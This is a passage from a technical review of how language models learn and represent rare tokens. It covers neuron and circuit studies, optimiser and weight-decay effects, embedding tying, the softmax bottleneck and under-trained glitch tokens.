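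All five models also needed more layers to settle on a prediction for rare words than for common ones. When the researchers applied the unembedding after each layer of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the model reached its final prediction about seven layers later for the lowest-frequency band than for the highest. Late MLPs contributed slightly more to the predictions of rarer words, which would fit a role for neurons near the output, but the researchers could not identify the cause.

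### Why rare-token neurons could still exist

Bayat Makou and colleagues see their result as consistent with *Distributed Specialization*, because neither study found a separate module for rare tokens. Their tests would have missed many kinds of specialised neuron.

To copy a rare word such as "quokka", a model only has to find it earlier in the text, but to predict it from a description of a small Australian marsupial, the model has to have learned what the word means. Specialised neurons might matter only for this kind of prediction. The agreement task doesn't test this either, because its answers, "is" and "are", are among the most common words in English.

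*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined tokens that models predicted well in contexts they had rarely met in training. Of these tokens, 61% had followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, compared with 11.2% of other tokens. This doesn't prove that the models copied them, but it is a reason for studies of rare-token neurons to separate tokens that already appear in the prompt from those that do not.

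The circuits are also too coarse to show individual neurons, so rare and common words could depend on different neurons in the same MLP and still have identical circuits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses a finer method to reduce agreement in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one head, and narrows that head's contribution to a single direction in its output. For agreement in the same model, the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues average 151 edges between whole components.

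The researchers also did not test features inside a component, such as directions that combine many neurons, or circuits specific to particular token positions. ACDC makes one decision about each edge for the whole prompt. In a separate check, bands differed very slightly in the positions at which their shared edges mattered, but the researchers did not test whether this difference affected performance.

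The transfer tests could also fail to detect changes in entropy neurons, because they count only how often the correct word ranks first. These neurons hardly affect the ranking, so a circuit could keep its accuracy without them. The plateau papers used the loss, which is sensitive to such changes.

The corrupted prompts may also cause ACDC to miss neurons that respond to frequency itself. Because the replacement words come from the same frequency band as the originals, such a neuron could have a similar activation in both versions of a prompt. Swapping its signal would then have little effect, so ACDC could prune the connection even if the model uses it. The pruned connection would still carry a signal suited to that band during the transfer tests.

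### Attention heads that look for rare words

The same heads appear to copy tokens of all frequencies. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend to the word to be copied belong to the universal core. However, older studies found heads that pick out rare words in the input.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) studied four machine translation models. In each, one head in the first layer was much more important to the predictions than the others in that layer, and it tended to attend to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the model trained on subtitles, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common tokens, this head attended to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In a sentence of ten tokens, a random choice would pick the rarest 10% of the time. The head may not track frequency itself, because the rarest words in a sentence often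 carry most of its meaning.

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) found a similar head in GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model. The study ranked the tokens at the start of each paragraph by frequency and measured how strongly each head attended to them when the model began its continuation. Head 2 in layer 1 favoured rare tokens the most, and it was also important for reproducing memorised paragraphs.

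The study suggests that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. This is a hypothesis, but rare words would identify a passage well. If words occurred independently, two particular words with a frequency of one per million would appear next to each other only about 0.3 times on average in 300 billion tokens. A model that recognised the pair could therefore narrow the search to very few passages.

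Both studies examine rare words in the input, which can help predict common words. They support the idea that some attention heads specialise in rare input tokens, but not that models use a separate circuit to predict rare tokens. The copying experiments could easily have missed such heads because all the words in a prompt had similar frequencies, so none stood out as rare.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that some attention heads copy text token by token, while others copy its meaning. Ablating 32 token-copying heads made models paraphrase text and code instead of repeating them exactly. In Llama-2-7B, the division between the two kinds of head was clearest for words made of several tokens. Rare names often consist of several tokens and have no synonyms, so they may depend especially on exact copying. Researchers could test this by ablating the same token-copying heads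 and comparing how well models then copy rare and common words.

Models also develop fewer induction heads during training when their architecture includes a component for copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added such a component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. The rest of the network developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet the modified models copied random sequences better.

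## How does training produce uneven capacity from uneven data?

Before training, the neurons in an MLP are interchangeable. They have the same connections, and their initial weights come from the same random distribution. How they differ after training depends on the exact starting weights, how often each token appears in the data, and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

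### Why the design cannot choose the neuron

Shuffling an MLP's neurons changes neither its function nor the course of its training. If $P$ reorders the neurons and $\theta$ stands for the weights, then

$$\mathcal{L}(P\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}(P\theta)=P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

A run that starts from shuffled weights therefore goes through the same steps, shuffled the same way. The shuffled starting weights are as likely as the original ones, so every neuron has the same chance of becoming a plateau neuron. If Pythia-410M has about 70 plateau neurons, two runs from different random weights would have only about one in the same position.

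Neurons that start with equal chances of specialising can still end up different. The architecture can make it very likely that some neurons will specialise, though it can't determine which ones. It can also influence where in the network this happens, because layers run in a fixed order and are not interchangeable.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) found this combination for grammar in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*. They trained versions of GPT-2 Small from different random seeds and measured how consistently each layer distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The layer-by-layer results had an average correlation of 0.98 between GPT-2 models and 0.66 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. The two families were also trained on different data, so the lower correlation can't be attributed to architecture alone.

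The most sensitive units overlapped by only 1.49% between two seeds. The researchers' usual selection contained about 467 of 9,216 units, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 5%, so the observed overlap was no greater than chance. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models use distinct internal circuits, but two models with identical circuits would also have a low overlap if their units were in a different order. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to match units by what they do rather than by position.

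### How small differences grow

If two neurons started with exactly the same weights, they would receive the same gradient at every step and never diverge. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, calculated how small random differences break this symmetry. They studied the soft committee machine, a network that simply adds up the activations of its $K$ hidden units:

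$$\sigma(\xi)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(J_i\cdot \xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is the input, $J_i$ contains the input weights of unit $i$, and $g$ is an S-shaped function. This "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same kind whose weights stay fixed. All output weights are fixed at 1, so no student unit starts with an assigned role.

With three units in each network, the student's units first became alike, each with about the same overlap, 0.26, with every teacher unit. The error stopped falling at roughly 0.02. Saad and Solla call this stall a plateau, a term unrelated to plateau neurons. The stall ended because this symmetric state is unstable. Once a student unit matches one teacher unit slightly better than the other teacher units, gradient descent increases the difference. The initial overlaps were random numbers below $10^{-12}$, and their differences grew exponentially until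 each student unit imitated a different teacher unit.

In a teacher-student model where some teacher units matter more than others, the student's units specialise to them one after another, starting with the most important. Capacity for rare tokens might similarly develop late because a rare pattern contributes little to the average loss. This is only an analogy, because the teacher-student model has no rare inputs and a unit's importance in it does not come from frequency.

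The architecture creates the symmetry, but the length of the stall also depends on the training algorithm. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units are more similar. Natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step according to how much it would change the network's output, does not stall at very low learning rates.

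### When units share the work instead

*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that specialisation depends strongly on the initial weights, although the soft committee machine makes it look inevitable. Earlier work had suggested that networks with S-shaped activation functions specialise and that networks with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, do not. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues reversed both results by choosing the initial weights.

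Their explanation starts with a linear network that has two hidden units. Each unit forms a pathway with input weights $w$ and an output weight $h$. Gradient descent changes $h^2$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ by the same amount, so the imbalance between them remains at its initial value throughout training. For standardised inputs, the imbalance $\lambda$ and the learning rate constant $k$ are

$$\lambda=h^2-\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad k=\sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2},$$

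where $s$ is the strength of the relationship that the pathway still has to learn. At $s=1$, a balanced pathway has a constant of 2, while one with an imbalance of 3 has a constant of 3.6.

The pathways compete because whatever the faster one learns reduces $s$ for the slower one. If the lead is large enough, the slower pathway barely learns, and one unit learns the task alone. If the two are evenly matched, they share it. In nonlinear networks with two hidden units, specialisation depended most on how unequal the initial output weights were.

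Jarvis and colleagues also tested the idea on an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They made the initial weights smaller in the encoder's early layers and larger in its last layer. Its units then corresponded more closely to separate properties of the images, while the reconstructions stayed about as good.

In a wide MLP, some neurons will start with unusually large output weights by chance, and the theory suggests that this could give them a lead. Specialisation that arose this way would still be emergent, because the design sets only the distribution of the initial weights and does not reserve any neuron. But the theory doesn't yet explain the plateau. None of these experiments used language models or rare classes, and their definition of specialisation, in which one unit handles a feature while the others stay inactive, is much stricter than having more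 influence on rare tokens.

### Why gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly

Random initial differences explain how neurons can diverge, but not why the result should depend on token frequency. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, examined the role of the optimiser. Their simplest model has no hidden layer and computes the logits as $Wx$. Each token $k$ has its own context, which makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and is always followed by that token. The gradient for the weight from context $k$ to token $j$ is

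$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{jk}}=\pi_k\,(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=k]),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ in that context, and $\mathbf{1}[j=k]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so every step includes the factor $\pi_k$. Sign descent uses only the gradient's sign and moves every weight by the same amount, which removes the factor.

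Suppose one token makes up 99% of the data and another makes up 1%. The model starts by giving each token a probability of 50% in each context. With a step size of 1, gradient descent takes 5 steps to raise the common token to 90% in its context and about 510 steps to do the same for the rare token. Sign descent with a step size of 0.1 takes 11 steps for each.

The delay grows with the imbalance. Kunstner and colleagues proved that with very small steps, the loss on class $k$ falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent, where $\pi_k$ is the class's frequency and $t$ is training time. On the idealised Zipf curve, the token of rank 10,000 would therefore take 10,000 times as long as the top token to reach the same low loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

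A larger step size cannot generally solve the problem, because steps large enough for rare classes can make training unstable for common ones. The two-token model is an exception, since one huge step would solve it. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the setting also favours sign descent because each class has its own weights.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, behaves much like sign descent. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If a weight's gradient is consistently small because its token is rare, both averages are small, and the division largely cancels the difference in scale.

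### Making image data as uneven as text

Kunstner and colleagues tested whether frequency causes the difference between optimisers by making the training data uneven for models that gradient descent normally trains well. They compared training losses, using either gradient descent on the full dataset or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches.

| Model | Uneven data | Result on uneven data | Result on balanced data |
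|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Ordinary text (WikiText-103) | SGD makes little or no progress on rare tokens, Adam improves on all | Not applicable |
| Convolutional image classifier | Handwritten digits, with about 10,000 rare classes added | Gradient descent makes almost no progress on the rare half | Both optimisers reach zero loss |
| ResNet18 image classifier | Photographs, class frequency proportional to 1/rank | SGD falls behind Adam | Similar performance |
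| Vision transformer | Photographs with uneven class frequencies | SGD falls behind Adam | Similar performance |
| Linear softmax model | Random inputs, class frequency roughly proportional to 1/rank | Gradient descent makes less progress on rare classes | Not compared |

For the digits, the researchers copied existing images and added a small barcode to mark each new class. The original ten classes had about 5,000 examples each and the new ones had 5 each, so each group made up about half of the data. Uneven text affects the average loss so much because thousands of rare classes together can make up half of the data. With only two classes, one of which makes up 1% of the data, failing to learn the rare one barely raises the average loss.

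The same gap appeared without random batches, so it can't be due only to rare examples missing from some batches. SGD performed better when Kunstner and colleagues gave rare classes more weight in the loss, which further supports frequency as a cause, though they do not claim it is the only one. Uneven frequency is also not sufficient by itself, since gradient descent can learn all classes quickly if individual examples have almost nothing in common.

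In these experiments, the difficulty comes from the interaction between the data and the optimiser. It doesn't require a transformer, and changing the class frequencies can create it in a network that otherwise learns without trouble.

### When common and rare items share weights

The two-token model gives each token separate weights, much as the unembedding gives each token its own row. A neuron in an MLP takes part in predicting many tokens, however, so common tokens can determine the sign of its gradients. Suppose the weight change that would help most is a mixture of two patterns, one for a common fact with a frequency of 99% and one for a rare fact with 1%:

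$$G=\frac{0.99}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{0.01}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.49\\0.49&0.50\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries are positive, so sign descent increases all four weights equally. This update matches the common fact's pattern, and the model learns nothing about the rare fact in this step. As the model learns the common fact, that fact's part of the gradient shrinks, so the model may still learn the rare fact later.

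Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, treats the weights as a matrix. It uses singular value decomposition to split the gradient into independent patterns and gives them all the same strength:

$$G=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad O=\sum_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

In the example, $s_1=0.99$ and $s_2=0.01$ both become 1, so the two facts receive equally large updates. In practice, Muon approximates this without computing the full decomposition.

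*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed this difference in a model that stores facts as associations between input and output vectors. The analysis assumed that the vectors for different facts are at right angles and that one of two groups of facts is more frequent. After one step from zero weights, Muon learned all facts almost equally well, but gradient descent did not. Learning with a simplified version of Adam was balanced for some choices of vectors but not for others. Where it was not balanced, the probability of the worst-learned fact could fall towards zero as the number of facts increased, when the best-learned fact was nearly certain. The paper extended the proof for Muon to many steps.

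The researchers also trained a language model with 160 million parameters on web text, using Muon for some weights and Adam for the rest. These are the losses after 10,000 steps for the version with an ordinary MLP:

| Weights trained with Muon | Loss on new text (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Attention queries and keys | 3.893 |
| Attention values and outputs | 3.764 |
| MLP output weights | 3.702 |
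| Attention values and outputs, all MLP weights | 3.586 |
| All attention and MLP weights | 3.565 |

Using Muon for the attention values and outputs and the MLPs produced 94% of the full improvement, while using it only for the queries and keys produced 9%. The MLP output weights alone accounted for more than 60%. Neurons affect the residual stream through these weights, so the choice of optimiser matters for the same kind of component that the plateau studies examine. But the losses cover all tokens, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from rare ones.

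Wang and colleagues did vary frequency in a second experiment, training the same kind of model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared often and most rarely. Muon, Adam and SGD were all nearly perfectly accurate on the most frequent people. On the rarest, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did substantially better than Adam. The improvement again came mainly from the attention values and outputs, and from the MLPs.

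The rare items in this experiment were people rather than tokens, and an answer about a rare person might begin with a common token, such as the name of a month. The result therefore shows that an optimiser can change how well a model learns rare associations. This is relevant to rare tokens, but the experiment did not directly measure how well the model learns them.

Muon also spread the strength of the weight matrices more evenly over their independent directions than Adam did. This counts against using heavy-tailed weights as a sign of specialisation for rare tokens, as Liu and colleagues tried to do. If better learning of rare items always made weights more heavy-tailed, Muon should have spread the strength less evenly than Adam. The comparison is indirect, because Wang and colleagues examined whole matrices and Liu and colleagues examined groups of 50 neurons.

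Later theory supports an advantage for Muon on uneven data. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves that Muon's loss scales better than gradient descent's in a similar memory model, including when the data are noisy. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) finds Muon particularly effective when the frequencies of facts follow a heavy-tailed power law. But it also finds that both Muon and SGD approach the best possible storage capacity over many steps. In that model, the optimiser may therefore affect how quickly a network learns rare facts more than how many it can eventually store.

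### Weight decay falls hardest on rare tokens

Training usually includes weight decay as well. As it shrinks the weights, a common token keeps pushing its own back up, but a rare token does so less often. In the two-token model, gradient descent with a weight penalty of strength $\lambda$ settles where the two forces balance:

$$\pi_k(1-p_k)=\tfrac12\lambda m_k .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient, not the imbalance of a pathway, and $m_k$ is the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect token. With $\lambda=0.01$, the common token ends at a probability of 98% and the rare one at 66%. Without the penalty, both would approach 100%. The average loss is 0.024 nats, although the loss on the rare token is 0.41. Adam would change this balance by rescaling the gradients, so the example explains the direction of the effect but not its size in a real model.

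*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports the same pattern in language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on film reviews. Tokens counted as rare if they occurred fewer than 1,026 times in the dataset. As weight decay increased, the loss rose on rare tokens but hardly changed on common ones. The average training loss stayed almost the same, so a developer who monitored only that average would miss the damage. The tested weight decay values went up to 2, far above the 0.1 common in practice, so the strongest effects may not occur in ordinary training.

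Weight decay also affects which kinds of neuron can survive training. A neuron that helps only with rare tokens receives useful gradients less often than one that helps with everything, but decay shrinks its weights just as steadily. Stronger decay might therefore remove rare-token neurons or leave only the few that are useful for many rare tokens at once, and the loss figures are compatible with either outcome.

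### Learning from the prompt or from the weights

Uneven data can also change the strategy a model learns. If the prompt contains both a rare item and the information needed to handle it, the model can use that information without having stored it in its weights.

In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of images and labels. The models learned to use the labels in the sequence when the data contained many rare classes and when examples of a class tended to appear close together. When the data lacked these properties, the models relied on labels stored in their weights. Models generally learned one strategy at the expense of the other, but a single model could learn both when class frequencies followed a Zipf distribution.

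Suraj Anand and colleagues showed in 2024 that the ability to handle entirely new tokens from context can appear early in training and then fade. They preserved it by repeatedly resetting the token embeddings, which prevented the model from relying on what it had stored about each token. When they later stopped the resets, the model could use its weights for common tokens and the context for rare ones.

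Training on skewed data does not always lead a model to devote more capacity to storing rare items. A general copying rule, like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, can produce a rare word without a neuron dedicated to that word.

### Frequencies first, context later

Models tend to learn how common each token is before they learn much about context, and the first gradient step shows why. Kunstner and colleagues derived the gradient for the unembedding row $w_k$ of token $k$ when all weights are zero and each of $c$ tokens has the same probability:

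$$\nabla_{w_k}\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{c}\,\bar{x}-\pi_k\,\bar{x}_k .$$

The vector $\bar{x}$ is the average input over all contexts, and $\bar{x}_k$ is the average over contexts followed by token $k$. The sign assumes that training minimises the loss. If the model can't yet distinguish contexts, these averages are nearly equal, and the update to $w_k$ is proportional to $\pi_k-1/c$. This makes tokens with more than an equal share of the data more likely and the rest less likely.

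On the idealised Zipf curve for 50,000 tokens, the dividing line is at about rank 4,400, so training would initially make the rarer 91% of the vocabulary less likely and the rest more likely. Sign descent would do the same. In line with this, Kunstner and colleagues observed in a linear model that the loss on rare classes rose before it fell.

After these single-token frequencies, or unigram statistics, models learn n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* followed a neuron that is active on German text. In the trained model, this neuron must be active for neurons in later layers to recognise and continue common German sequences.

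The German neuron and the n-gram neurons formed separately early in training and only later began to work together. At first, the German neuron partly raised the probability of tokens common in German, while the n-gram neurons promoted likely continuations. Both the German neuron and the complete circuit developed gradually.

A neuron's role at one checkpoint may not last. Many neurons that responded to particular contexts appeared at about the same time early in training, but the model later unlearned most of them. The neurons in the growing plateau could also lose their roles.

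### What the experiments leave unmeasured

In experiments, changing the optimiser, the weight decay or the data distribution can change how well a model learns rare items while its architecture stays the same. Most of these experiments measured loss or accuracy and did not examine whether specialised neurons appeared or vanished. Those that examined individual units studied grammar, German text or small networks without rare classes.

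Researchers could connect the two lines of research by training copies of one language model from the same initial weights, changing a single setting in each. They could then rank the neurons by their influence on rare tokens and on common tokens that are equally hard to predict. They would also need to compare models with a similar loss on rare tokens, because otherwise a larger plateau might only reflect a difference in how well the models predict those tokens.

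Training with Muon might weaken the plateau by spreading what the model learns about rare tokens over more neurons, or strengthen it by letting rare-token neurons develop sooner. Giving rare tokens more weight in the loss would test whether the plateau depends on their limited share of the gradient. If the plateau stayed much the same under all these changes, the parts of the transformer the copies share would become a more likely explanation.

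## What does the fixed design of an ordinary transformer contribute?

An ordinary transformer has a separate row for each token in its embedding and unembedding matrices, while its neurons and attention heads each serve many tokens. If the design reserves any capacity for rare tokens, that capacity is in those rows.

### A row for every token

GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, so its embedding contains

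$$50{,}257 \times 768 = 38{,}597{,}376$$

parameters. The same matrix serves as the unembedding. The whole model has about 124 million parameters, so 31% of them belong to individual tokens. That is about eight times as many as the last MLP has. The share shrinks as models grow. According to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, the two vocabulary matrices make up about 73% of Pythia-70M but only 9% of Pythia-2.8B.

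The design gives the rarest token as many embedding parameters as "the". The rarer half of the vocabulary makes up only a small part of the text but has half of the rows of the embedding matrix, or 19.3 million parameters in GPT-2 Small.

These rows also pass the intervention test for specialisation. Suppose a model gives a rare token a probability of 0.001 and we delete that token's unembedding row. The model can no longer predict the token, but the loss on any other token at that position changes by only 0.001 nats. Each token's rows are also accessed separately, because the token's number in the vocabulary selects its embedding row, and its unembedding row produces only that token's logit. This capacity is architectural and modular, but the design provides it for all tokens, not rare ones in particular.

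A token's unembedding row only fixes a direction, because the token's logit is the dot product of that row and the model's final vector. To predict a rare word from a description, the attention heads and MLPs must turn the description into a final vector that points towards that word's row. The plateau neurons contribute to that vector. Separate rows therefore explain how a model can distinguish rare tokens, but not how it predicts when one of them should come next.

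### The tokeniser decides what is rare

Byte-pair encoding fixes the vocabulary before the network starts training, often using a smaller or different collection of text from the one the network trains on. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced some odd tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to single documents. One document that repeated a long string of "Lorem ipsum" text as a variable name produced several tokens. Another, a file of solutions to a word game, produced tokens for Swiss German dialects.

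Each of these strings has a permanent row in the embedding matrix, however rarely it appears in the training text. With another vocabulary, the same string would be split into more common pieces, and this rare token would not exist. The tokeniser comes from data, but it counts as architectural here because it is fixed before the network trains. It partly determines how unequal the token frequencies are during training.

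### One matrix or two?

GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding, which means that one matrix does both jobs. Pythia keeps two. The difference matters for rare tokens because the two jobs produce different updates. For an unembedding row $w_k$, a final vector $x$ and a correct token $t$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k}=(p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=t])\,x .$$

Training moves token $k$'s output row towards the final hidden state $x$ when $k$ is the correct next token, and away from $x$ at every other position. In an untied model, an input embedding row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the input, so a rare token's row stays still for most of training. In a tied model, the same row is also the output row, so predictions about other tokens keep moving it.

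Lopardo and colleagues found that when a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the matrix is shaped mainly by its use at the output. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied unembedding and 0.525 with the untied embedding. During the first 1,000 steps of a tied run, about 70% of the gradient signal came from the output side.

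The two OLMo versions also differ in their training data, so Lopardo and colleagues tested the cause directly by multiplying the input gradients by five. The tied matrix moved only slightly in the expected direction. Its similarity to the untied embedding rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied unembedding fell from 0.384 to 0.369. They ran each setting once and did not report results for rare tokens separately.

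Developers now often decide whether to tie the input and output embedding matrices based on model size. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that still tie them. The plateau appears in both GPT-2, which ties the matrices, and Pythia, which doesn't, so tying can't be necessary for the plateau, though it could affect its strength.

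### Fifty thousand tokens in 768 dimensions

Each token has its own row, but the logits can't vary independently, because all 50,257 of them in GPT-2 Small come from one vector of 768 numbers. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described this as a limit on which predictions a model can express.

A model with three tokens and a final vector of only one number shows the problem. Let the rows be 1, 0 and −1, and let three contexts produce the final vectors 2, 0 and −2. The logits are

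$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-2\\0&0&0\\-2&0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with one row for each context and one column for each token. The first context favours the first token and the third context favours the third, but no context can favour the second. Its probability never exceeds one third, whatever the final vector is. Other weights would not help, since one of three numbers always lies between the other two, or ties with one of them.

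In general, let $A$ be the matrix of true log-probabilities for all contexts and tokens. Its rank is the number of independent patterns it contains. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) states the theorem compactly: if the final vector has $d$ numbers and

$$d<\operatorname{rank}(A)-1,$$

the model must get at least one context wrong. If each of the three contexts should give its own token a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1, then $A$ has rank 3, so one dimension is too few and two are enough.

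The theorem does not show that models must predict rare tokens poorly. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context almost exactly the right probability, for a vocabulary of any size. One can place all the rows around a circle and point the final vector at the right one. A model can therefore predict a rare token that is clearly the best continuation. But it can't set the probabilities of all tokens freely at once, so the restriction falls mostly on the many unlikely candidates.

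A prediction that a model can express may still be hard to learn. If 50,000 rows of length 1 were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would be so close that the final vector would need a length of more than 300 million to give one token a probability of 90%. Hundreds of dimensions make this far easier, but researchers disagree about how much of a problem remains. *Copy-Paste Language Models* cites evidence that the bottleneck partly limits real models. Godey and Artzi cite 2022 work by Grivas and colleagues, who showed that some token rankings are impossible but found that this rarely matters in practice.

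Godey and Artzi argue that the greater harm occurs in training. The gradient at the output has one entry per vocabulary token, but the unembedding compresses it to $d$ numbers before it reaches the rest of the model. In five model families, they found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm was lost. The surviving part is larger than these figures suggest because it is at right angles to the lost part. When the lost part has 95% of the original norm, the surviving part has 31%, and at 99% it still has 14%. In GPT-2 Small, 768 directions chosen at random would preserve about 12%.

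Godey and Artzi measured the effect on learning by training eight models of about 2 billion parameters whose output layers had ranks from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to match the lowest-rank model's performance after about 11 billion. But a low rank restricts both the predictions and the gradients, so this experiment does not separate the two effects.

They therefore also used an artificial language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can express this rule for any vocabulary, yet training failed at every learning rate they tried once the vocabulary reached 131,072 symbols. Because the total amount of text stayed the same as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 symbols, the average number of occurrences per symbol fell from about 40,000 to about 300, and those 300 came from far fewer separate sequences. Rarity, as well as compression, may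 therefore have contributed to the failure. Repeating the test with a fixed number of examples per symbol would help separate the two effects.

### Why rare tokens' rows drift together

In many trained models, the rows of the vocabulary matrix point in similar directions instead of spreading out evenly. Gao and colleagues named this the representation degeneration problem in 2019. A possible cause is the gradient for unembedding rows. A rare token is almost never the correct next token, so nearly all updates to its row push it away from the current final vector. The rows of other rare tokens get the same pushes and move the same way. In 2021, Biś and colleagues called this the common enemy effect and showed that most of the clustering is a shift of all the rows together. After they subtracted the average row from every row, the rows were spread almost evenly.

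*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) traced the degeneration of token embeddings to the updates of rare tokens, using models that kept the rare tokens' embeddings frozen until a chosen training step.

This looks like a consequence of the softmax output layer, which is part of the design. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that the explanation is incomplete. At each position, the pushes on all rows add up to zero:

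$$\sum_k (p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=t])\,x=(1-1)\,x=0 .$$

Plain gradient descent can't move the output layer's average row, but Adam can because it rescales each token's updates separately. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared gradient, whose square root Adam divides by, is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. A token that is 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets an effective learning rate about 100 times as high.

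Suppose the correct token's row moves by +0.50 along $x$, another common token's by −0.49 and a rare token's by −0.01. The three moves add up to zero. If Adam multiplies only the rare token's step by 100, that step becomes −1.00 and the total becomes −0.99.

Coupled Adam, their modified optimiser, uses the same average squared gradient for every token in the vocabulary matrix. They also tried SGD for that matrix, with a specially tuned learning rate. All other weights used ordinary Adam. These are their results for a model with 125 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text:

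| Optimiser for the vocabulary matrix | Length of average row, relative to a typical row | Isotropy (1 = evenly spread) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.82 | 0.10 | 3.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.83 | 2.97 |
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.00 |

The architecture is the same in all three rows of the table, so it can't produce the drift by itself. The model had slightly lower loss without rescaling by token frequency in the vocabulary matrix, which qualifies the earlier finding that Adam's rescaling helps models learn rare tokens. But the loss is averaged over all tokens, so it could hide worse performance on rare ones. Coupled Adam was also slightly worse than Adam in models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, until Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used four times as much text.

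Architecture may still play some part. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on the most text, the relative length of the average row fell from 0.41 to 0.14 but did not reach zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying contributes, because large Pythia models, which don't use it, have more evenly spread rows than similar models. They did not test this. The collapse also doesn't happen in every setting. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found that the rows of BART, an older text-generation model, did not collapse during further training on news articles, although tokens of similar frequency were still close together.

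The drift could help to explain why a few neurons influence so many rare tokens. If we ignore the final LayerNorm, neuron $i$ changes the logit of token $k$ by

$$\Delta z_k=n_i\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\cdot w_k .$$

If thousands of rare tokens' rows share a component, a neuron that writes along it raises or lowers all those tokens' logits at once. The layers before the unembedding would also receive similar training signals for different rare tokens, because the gradient that reaches the final vector is the average of the rows, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the correct token's row. Both points follow from the formulas, but nobody appears to have tested them on the plateau. Researchers could test them by ranking the neurons in models trained with Adam and with Coupled Adam. If the plateau depends on the shared component, it should be weaker with Coupled Adam.

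### Tokens that hardly train at all

Some tokens have a row in the embedding matrix but almost no training examples. They are called glitch tokens because they can make a model produce nonsense. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from the GPT-2 tokeniser.

Land and Bartolo showed how to find such tokens from a model's weights. In an untied model, an embedding row whose token never appears gets no gradient, so weight decay can shrink it towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the row would shrink to 5% of its starting length in 100,000 steps. In tied models, the output side still updates the row, so Land and Bartolo instead looked for rows that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.

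They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its tokens, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%.

| Model | Tokeniser | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 | 999 |
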